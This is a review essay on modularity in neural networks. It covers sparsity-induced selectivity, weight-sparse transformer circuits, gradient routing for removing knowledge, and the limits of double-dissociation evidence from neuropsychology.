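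Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in wording. Most of the arithmetic tasks come in two versions, one in symbols and one in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. The researchers checked whether similar text could explain the shared neurons. Grouping tasks by shared neurons recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by text similarity scored 0.39 with the best of four measures. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks in different domains after the researchers controlled for each measure, but the effect was much weaker with the measure that compares whole sentences, so similar wording probably explains part of the pattern.

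These results don't explain why the selective neurons develop. The researchers ran the same overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. They conclude that the finer organisation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and was not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. They suggest that separate neurons keep simultaneous computations from interfering, which is plausible but untested here. Experiments that change one training condition at a time provide better evidence about causes.

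### Penalising connections

One possible cause is pressure to use few connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to do five tasks at once. In the main version, the input is two seven-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, and the network must output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Another version uses logical operations such as AND and OR, and a third uses arithmetic on pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers also trained a very small transformer on the main version.

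They added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = average task error + l × average size of the weights

The penalty strength *l* controls how much training favours small weights. By default, training uses an L1 penalty, which is based on each weight's absolute value |w| and tends to reduce unhelpful weights to zero.

To find the part of a trained network that serves one task, researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured the squared change in that task's output. In each layer, they kept the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, except any whose effect was practically zero, and zeroed the rest at once. The remaining subnetwork is selective if it can do its own task but not the other four.

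They also scored how selective each weight is. Let pᵣ be the share of a weight's squared effects that falls on task *r*. The score is

(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The score is 0 if the weight affects all five tasks equally and 1 if it affects only one. Suppose a weight changes one task's output by 2 and another's by 1, and doesn't change the other three. Its squared effects are 4 and 1, so their shares of the total are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 0.6. The researchers then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more influence to weights with larger effects. They counted a weight's effect on a task as zero if the weight was outside that task's top quarter, which makes the weights look somewhat more selective than they are.

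In the deepest hidden layer, the median score across 30 networks was 0.277 with no penalty, 0.481 at a penalty strength of 1 and 0.883 at a strength of 5. Doubling the strength to 10 had no further effect. The first layer stayed much less selective, probably because all five tasks need similar early processing of the same two numbers.

The penalty also made the subnetworks smaller. Without it, each kept about a quarter of the weights, as expected from the selection rule, and lost some accuracy on its own task. At a strength of 5, each kept far fewer weights but nearly matched the full network's accuracy. Activity varied along fewer directions too. Its entropy fell from 3.28 with no penalty to 2.28 at a strength of 15, or from about 27 effective directions to 10 if the entropy uses natural logarithms. However, the directions in which activity varies need not be the ones with the largest causal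 effects.

Penalising squared weights (an L2 penalty) produced larger and less accurate subnetworks than an L1 penalty did, and they were less selective in the deeper layers. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the L2 penalty shrinking weights without making them exactly zero. Rotating the weights can also change the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty. Suppose a unit could receive a signal through the weights (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71). The squares add up to about 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first and about 1.41 in the second. Unlike an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty therefore favours computations that line up with individual units.

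Some of the increase in selectivity may therefore come from a change of axes. An unpenalised network, like the tanh networks, might already keep its tasks in separate subspaces that aren't aligned with individual units. Looking for such subspaces in the unpenalised networks would be necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

In another experiment, the researchers passed the output of the addition subnetwork, along with *a*, to the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b), without retraining either. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, the combination was at least as accurate as the full network. It also worked without any penalty, although the subnetworks were much larger, so a network can contain reusable parts that are not compact.

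Giving one task more weight in training did not reliably separate it from the others. When the researchers multiplied the error on ab or a(a + b) by five, accuracy rose on all five tasks. When they did the same for a² or b², accuracy on that task rose and average accuracy on the others fell, but the subnetworks were less selective than when ab or a(a + b) had the extra weight.

Sparsity thus seems to increase both concentration and causal selectivity in these small networks, at least on their own axes. It is unclear whether the sparsity penalty makes the full network worse, because Shi and colleagues compare each subnetwork with a full network trained under the same penalty. They also tested the subnetworks on the same examples they had used to choose the weights. Keeping only a subnetwork shows that it is enough for a task, but not that the task fails without it.

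### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed sparsity much more strictly on small language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

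For each task, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could keep the loss down to 0.15 while everything outside it was held at its average activation. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits were thus both sufficient and necessary for their tasks, which is strong evidence of concentration.

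The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

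The evidence for causal selectivity is less direct, because the main tests measure how removing a circuit affects its own task, not the other 19 tasks. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so those components may also have other functions. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also served other tasks, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. A weight can still be part of several circuits and contribute differently to each.

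Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

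An option that takes less compute might be to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its hidden states and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the dense model has a corresponding direction that spans multiple units. The result is preliminary, and the effect was weaker in a second example, which tested when to end a line of code with a colon.

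### Lazy and rich learning

Besides sparsity, the size of the weights before training can affect how many directions hidden states occupy. Learning is called *lazy* when a network fits a task through small adjustments that leave its hidden states close to their random starting arrangement, and *rich* when the network reorganises its hidden states around the structure of the task.

The initial size of a network's weights affects how many directions it uses after training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, and training has to raise the product of the weights by 1. If both weights start at 10, each needs to grow by only 0.5%, but if both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold. Large initial weights therefore tend to produce lazy learning, in which hidden states keep the many directions of the random start, while small ones tend to produce rich learning, which usually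 leaves fewer directions in use.

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) used this to study when separate modules are useful. The networks first learned task A, placing six plants on a circular dial, each with a summer position and a winter position. The angle between the two positions was the same for every plant. They then learned task B, which had new plants and an angle that was the same as in task A, slightly different or very different. Finally, they returned to task A.

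The researchers compared a single recurrent network of 50 units with a modular one that had 25 units for each task and a shared output layer. They multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2, and trained the networks on 305 sequences of trials from an earlier experiment with people. To measure dimensionality, they counted the directions needed to explain 99% of the variation in the hidden states. This number fell sharply in both kinds of network as the initial weights became smaller.

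The single and modular networks both learned each task almost perfectly when first trained on it. With large initial weights, they also retained task A about equally well after learning task B. With small initial weights, learning B reduced the single network's performance on A, especially when the angles were very different, while the modular network was largely unaffected. Korte and colleagues suggest that tasks compete little when many directions are available, so separate modules make little difference.

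The modular network's resistance to forgetting is partly built in. According to the published equations, which include no bias terms, the module for task A is completely inactive while the network learns task B, so training on B can't change any weight that A uses. The single network is more informative because it shows that a network can sometimes resist forgetting without this protection.

It also shows that concentrating activity in fewer directions is not enough on its own to separate tasks. When learning was rich, the single network's activity occupied fewer directions, but its task subspaces remained more entangled than those of the modular network. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, activity became more concentrated while weights became more selective.

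These measurements concern variation in hidden states, not the effects of removing directions. Korte and colleagues' "ablations" change the architecture, for example by enlarging the modules, and do not damage a trained network. The researchers also caution that the size of the initial weights affects how learning proceeds as well as how many directions the network uses. Separate modules did not lower accuracy on either task, but the modular network carried over little from task A to task B, even when the angle was the same.

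### Controlling what each part learns

Gradient routing creates separation by letting researchers choose in advance where a network will learn something. In ordinary training, the gradient for each example indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask of 1 lets the example update a part of the network, and a mask of 0 prevents it. Every part still contributes to the network's prediction on that example, because the mask applies only to the gradient. Per-layer supervision also changes the training signal, but it doesn't assign particular data to particular parts.

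In a small demonstration, a network learned to compress pictures of handwritten digits into an encoding of 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. During training, digits 0 to 4 could influence only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. Training also penalised large values in the encoding. A separate decoder, then trained on the second half alone, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would not have produced this separation, because an encoding learned from one set of digits normally allows good reconstruction of the other set too.

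The method can also align a concept with one axis of a language model's residual stream. While training a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues restricted updates from the word "California" to the first dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The words most closely aligned with this dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had routed only "California". Adding a single number to that dimension made the model write about California. The model may also represent California elsewhere, as with the 64 neurons that can switch on a task.

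Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related words absorption. Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also helps predict related text that the researchers did not label. This reduces the error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing. To test this, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, routing those stories to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. But the more data they routed, the worse the model became at predicting other stories.

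They then tried to isolate knowledge of virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and removed those 640 neurons after training. To repair the model, they trained it for 32 steps on general text. They then trained it for 20 steps on two examples of hazardous biology text to see whether the knowledge would return. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the undamaged model.

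| Text | After removal | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Immediately after the removal, performance on general text had worsened more than performance on biology, so the earlier selectivity score would be slightly negative (−0.07). It rises to 0.70 only after the retraining. The 640 neurons were evidently important for general text too, probably because ordinary text could still update them. The lasting difference shows that general language was much easier to recover than virology. That is useful for removing dangerous knowledge, but one would expect a module to separate the two more cleanly.

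A stricter separation can make the model worse. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a test in which text repeated in the training data could update only one group of MLP neurons, and all other text could update only a second group. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the first group was removed, and removing it made performance worse still. The paper's explanation is that a network needs some neurons that learn from all the text.

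Later versions of gradient routing try to reduce these drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared the original method with ordinary training on imperfectly filtered data. The original method's final loss was only about as low as ordinary training reached a fifth of the way through. The paper's variant, selective gradient masking, removed unwanted knowledge with less harm to other knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts. Hazardous text updates only those experts. General text trains the original experts while the removable ones are switched off, so the original experts learn to work without them.

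In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build the separation into the architecture. They add several small modules to each MLP block, one for each category of sensitive data, and keep a large core for general knowledge. The label on each piece of training data determines which modules it activates and updates, so the model doesn't need the learned router of a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off a module removes the corresponding knowledge and leaves the other modules in place. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, they found evidence that one model trained this way can replace several models, each trained without a different category of data. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic had not applied it to its production models when they published it in July 2026.

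## What does selectivity prove about modularity?

Selectivity alone proves little about modularity. A selective direction matters more to one task than to a second, but the network may have no part that serves only the second task. Finding another part of the network that matters more to the second task is much better evidence. Even then, both tasks may use both parts to different degrees, or the network may have learned the same computation twice.

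### From selective directions to a modular network

The inference from selective directions to a modular network usually has four steps:

1. Removing a direction lowers the score on task A much more than the score on task B.
2. Task A therefore depends on that direction more than task B does.
3. Removing another direction has the reverse effect, so each task has a part of its own.
4. The network as a whole is therefore modular.

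Any of these steps can fail. Task A may lose more points only because it is easier to disrupt. The reverse effect may be missing, as it was for the Chinese and English neurons in 12 of 17 models. And the most selective directions may not be typical. In Qwen2.5-32B, the neurons with weaker effects were much less selective than those with the strongest effects. Leavitt and Morcos warn against assuming that one unit represents the others.

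Concentration can't fill these gaps, because an effect can be concentrated with or without being selective:

| | Each direction serves every task | Each direction serves one task |
|---|---|---|
| Few directions carry the effect | Shared bottleneck | Private codes |
| Many directions carry the effect | Entangled code | Separable subspaces |

In a shared bottleneck, every task depends on the same few directions, like the massive activations in Llama-7B. With private codes, each task has a few directions of its own. Separable subspaces also give each task its own directions, but each subspace has many dimensions and may spread over every neuron. In an entangled code, many directions each serve several tasks. A network can look entangled on one set of axes and separable on another, as the tanh networks did.

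Only the right-hand column is modular. A concentrated interface shared by all tasks is evidence of reuse and against separate modules at that point in the network. If a few directions of the Shared code that Ma and colleagues fitted carried its effect on every operation, the operations would all depend on the same information in the same place. Modules could still exist before or after that layer, since one set of weights might copy a variable from the code while another checked a claim about that variable.

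### The case for double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have relied on double dissociations since the 1950s. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a well-known pair of patients with reading problems. One, KT, could read every regular word and invented word, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". The other, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The usual explanation is that people have one route that applies spelling rules and another that looks up whole words, and that each patient had lost a different one.

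WB's opposite problem makes it unlikely that KT struggled with irregular words only because they are harder. But some pairs of opposite deficits can still come from a single damaged system, which neuropsychologists call a resource artefact. Suppose that two tasks use the same pool of units and respond differently to its loss:

| Share of the pool left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
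| 70% | 90% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 40% |

The lightly damaged network does better on A than on B, and the heavily damaged one does better on B than on A, although there is only one pool. The sign that one pool could be enough is that the lightly damaged network beats the other on both tasks. In a stronger form of double dissociation, one damaged network does better than the other on A and worse on B. A single pool can't produce that pattern if having more of it never hurts performance. Rescaling a task's scores also doesn't affect the stronger form as long as the scores stay in the same order, but it can change whether a network lost more points on A or on B.

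### Double dissociations without modules

Even the stronger form doesn't require separate modules. In 1988, Tim Shallice listed several kinds of system that could produce a double dissociation without them, including overlapping processing regions and continuous maps. The visual cortex is one such map, where damage in different places affects sight in different parts of the visual field. Bullinaria notes that there is no natural boundary between these places, so a researcher who tested only two distant points would find what looked like two modules.

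But Shallice doubted that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. In 1995, David Plaut tested this with a network that turned the spellings of 40 words into their meanings and then into their pronunciations. In the network, 98 units represented features of meaning, and "clean-up" units exchanged signals with them until the network settled on a word's meaning.

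Plaut wanted to explain two patients, one who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another who read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Cutting connections from the spelling units mainly harmed the network's reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed its reading of concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the direct ones.

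Every word used both sets of connections, so neither was a module for abstract or concrete words. The double dissociation still revealed two parts with different functions, but it would be a mistake to name them after the tasks they affect most. Bullinaria thinks much of the disagreement over Plaut's result is about the word "module", and suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word.

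More troubling, the same kind of damage can produce either deficit. Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, point out that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network sometimes harmed abstract words more and sometimes concrete ones. They repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only two sets of units, one for sound and one for meaning. They trained ten copies on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten further copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damaging the connections between sound and meaning produced both kinds of deficit at every level of severity, while damaging those within the meaning layer produced only deficits for concrete words.

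Chance could explain much of the first result. Suppose each word has an even chance of surviving the damage, whatever its type. With 20 abstract and 60 concrete words, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Among 100 damaged copies, the most extreme differences would be about 30 points in each direction. Chance can't explain the one-sided result within the meaning layer so easily, which is why Malharin and Magnuson take it as a sign of partial modularity. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar argument about a network with a single mechanism, where apparent double dissociations came from the two tails of a bell curve.

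### Does the size of the network matter?

Results from small networks are especially likely to mislead, because a single unit can have a large effect without having any identifiable function. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 16 hidden units on strings of eight binary digits. The network had to copy 224 of the strings unchanged. For the other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, it had to copy the first five digits and flip the last three. The table gives some of the strongest effects in a typical network.

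| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescale all weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two single connections show an almost perfect double dissociation, but calling each of them a module would be odd. Bullinaria and Chater conclude that the dissociation doesn't reveal a function that such units and connections perform.

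Their 1995 study tested larger networks, and the double dissociations disappeared. Only single dissociations remained, in which damage impaired the exceptions more than the rule. Bullinaria explains that examples of a rule reinforce each other during training, so the network's answers to them end up further from the point where they would change, and it takes more damage to make them wrong.

Bullinaria tests whether a network is large enough by dividing each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all contributions to that output. If every ratio is well below 1, no single unit can change the answer much. In networks with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total because others cancelled them, but with 100 hidden units very few were. To be large enough by this test, a network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task.

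Language models are much larger than this, but the super weight in Llama-7B shows that size alone doesn't guarantee distributed effects. The ratio is a better guide than the number of units.

Large distributed networks can also produce a double dissociation if two influences on learning oppose each other. In a later experiment, Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, showing each irregular item about 30 times as often as each regular one. Light damage mostly affected the regular items, and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so particular amounts of each gave a strong double dissociation even though the network had no modules.

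This needed a careful balance, but a similar balance may arise naturally. Rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language, so the surviving irregular words are often common. Language models also see far more examples of some tasks than others, so researchers who compare the fragility of two tasks should consider how often each appeared in training.

### Two units that serve both tasks

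Suppose that removing unit 1 lowers the score on task A by 30 points and on task B by 10, while removing unit 2 lowers A by 10 and B by 30. This is a double dissociation in the stronger form. Each unit has a selectivity score of 0.5 and just meets the one-third rule that Salomone and colleagues applied to Command A+. The double-dissociation index is 0.20. Yet both tasks depend on both units, and if the losses are additive, the unit that matters less to a task accounts for a quarter of that task's total dependence on the two.

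Whether this network is modular depends on which transformations a researcher allows. Suppose A's score weights the two activations by 3 and 1, and B's weights them by 1 and 3. These directions are about 53° apart, and an invertible map can separate them by stretching one direction only twice as much as another. The network is partly modular on its own units and fully modular after this stretch. An invertible map can separate any two tasks that each depend on activation along a single direction, as long as the two directions differ, but it may need extreme stretching if they are close together. It is therefore important to limit the stretching, as Saha and colleagues do.

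The same four numbers could also come from groups of neurons with different internal structures. One group might contain some neurons whose removal lowers performance on A alone by 20 points and others whose removal lowers performance on both tasks by 10 points, with the other group arranged the same way for B. Alternatively, every neuron in the first group might matter three times as much to A as to B. Removing smaller sets of neurons from that group would distinguish the two cases. If the neurons differ, removing some sets would affect only A, whereas if they are all alike, every set would show the same three-to-one ratio.

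### Replies to the objections

One reply is to test many lesions and report all of them. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* applied 1,000 random lesions to each of several networks that stored knowledge about living and non-living things. Some networks were fully distributed, while others had partly separate channels for different kinds of information. On average, double dissociations appeared only in networks with separate channels that relied on them to different degrees for the two kinds of thing. But by picking rare lesions, the researchers could find them in the fully distributed networks too. So the average effect was a useful guide to modularity, but individual cases were not.

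Researchers also need a baseline that reflects how the network behaves. Bullinaria and Chater tested networks with random weights, which can't have learned any modules. They compared error counts with chi-squared tests, and 806 of 10,000 tests gave a *p*-value below 0.01, about eight times as many as expected. This is probably because the test treats errors as independent, whereas a network tends to make the same error on similar inputs. When they divided the input strings by a different rule, significant results were much rarer than expected. Comparing selected units with matched random sets avoids some of this problem, because both sets come from the same network and are tested on the same tasks.

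A claim of modularity is also stronger if it holds under several measures, which it did not for the mathematics experts in Command A+.

These checks make a double dissociation more reliable, but they don't reveal what each part does. Bullinaria and Chater point out that long-term and short-term memory could share a large and complex set of modules and differ in only two, one specific to each. Damage to those two would still produce a double dissociation. Chater later concluded that, as an abstract principle, double dissociation can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, so researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) were more optimistic, and used models of spelling to argue that damage could provide useful evidence about networks with blurred boundaries.

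Another reply is to treat modularity as a matter of degree and level rather than a yes-or-no property. A double-dissociation index measures the degree, and Saha and colleagues' three families of maps distinguish the levels. The term "modular" is then meaningful only with a stated level and a measured strength, which removes much of the disagreement about the word.

### What if no unit is selective?

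A search that finds no selective units is weak evidence against modularity. The network may represent the tasks along directions that don't match single units, or redundant units may hide the effect of removing any one of them. Similarly, neuroscientists have searched the human language network extensively without finding a reliable separation between grammar and meaning in individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Saha and colleagues point out that the two might still separate at another level of description.

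Random lesions can also fail to reveal modules that do line up with units. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. Removing ten units at random has about a 5% chance of sparing division completely, and removing 40 has about a one in 200,000 chance, so large random lesions will almost always damage both modules. Strokes are different because they destroy neighbouring tissue, and neurons with related functions are often close together. The units of an ordinary MLP block have no such neighbourhoods, so researchers have to choose which units to remove.

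Failing to find modules is more informative when the search covers more possibilities, especially if the same search finds modules where they are known to exist. For example, the finding that no linear map could separate two tasks that differed only by a delay was much better evidence of shared computation than a failure to find selective neurons would have been, though it applies only to linear maps.

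### Do tasks reuse the same weights?

Double dissociation tests whether tasks can fail separately, but not whether a network uses the same part wherever it needs the same computation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tested both in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020). They call a network specialised if it uses different weights for different functions, and say it reuses a module if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. They treat both as matters of degree.

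The researchers study weights rather than units because a unit can simply pass signals along, so two tasks might share a unit but process its signals with different weights. To find the weights a task needs, they freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Each weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept. Training rewards performance on the task and penalises keeping weights, so the final mask should keep only the useful ones. The mask can't rescale weights, which limits its ability to build a new function. Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights that the task used.

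In one experiment, networks received four numbers and had to calculate a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Both sums require the same operation, so one adder would be enough. The simple feedforward network handled one pair at a time, because it couldn't use the same weights for two sums at once. The other network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers for a + b, followed by the percentage for c + d.

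| Weights kept | Feedforward network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Only those for a + b | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
| All except those for a + b | 20 / 94 | 2 / 100 |
| Only those for c + d | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| All except those for c + d | 92 / 21 | 99 / 2 |

This is one of the clearest double dissociations in any trained network, and both tasks are addition. The networks had learned addition separately for each pair of inputs. A researcher who knew only the ablation results might have inferred two different abilities. The LSTM's results also make it unlikely that the masks picked different spare copies of one adder, because an unused copy would have kept a + b working after the removal.

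Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled in a different order for each task. A new first layer could have undone each shuffle and left the rest of the network unchanged. Instead, the networks shared few weights until they began to run out of free ones. When the researchers made already-used weights more likely to be included at the start, the later layers shared many more, so reuse was possible but training didn't usually produce it. They argue that reuse requires a network to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, which is hard to learn when the same weights must both move information and transform it.

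A test with written commands suggests that this can affect how networks combine skills. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other commands appeared in combinations. The remaining subnetwork did badly on combinations that included "jump", and the mask had removed almost half of the LSTM's output weights for the jumping action. If the network had used one general rule for repeating any action, the other commands should have been enough to preserve that rule. They conclude that the network had probably learned separate weights for particular combinations.

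Image classifiers also had weights that mattered mainly to one class. When the researchers learned a mask from nine of ten classes, accuracy fell sharply on the missing class but changed little on the others. A network without the weights specific to aeroplanes, for example, tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The remaining weights evidently still detected features that these classes share.

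The pattern changed when different operations had the same inputs and outputs. In networks that added or multiplied the same two numbers on request, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. Csordás and colleagues therefore argue that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on how similar the tasks are. This matters for the Shared interface because all of a language model's tasks use tokens as input and output. The model's operations might share a code partly for that reason, even if they process it with different weights. Learning a mask for one operation and testing the remaining subnetwork on another would help show how much processing they share.
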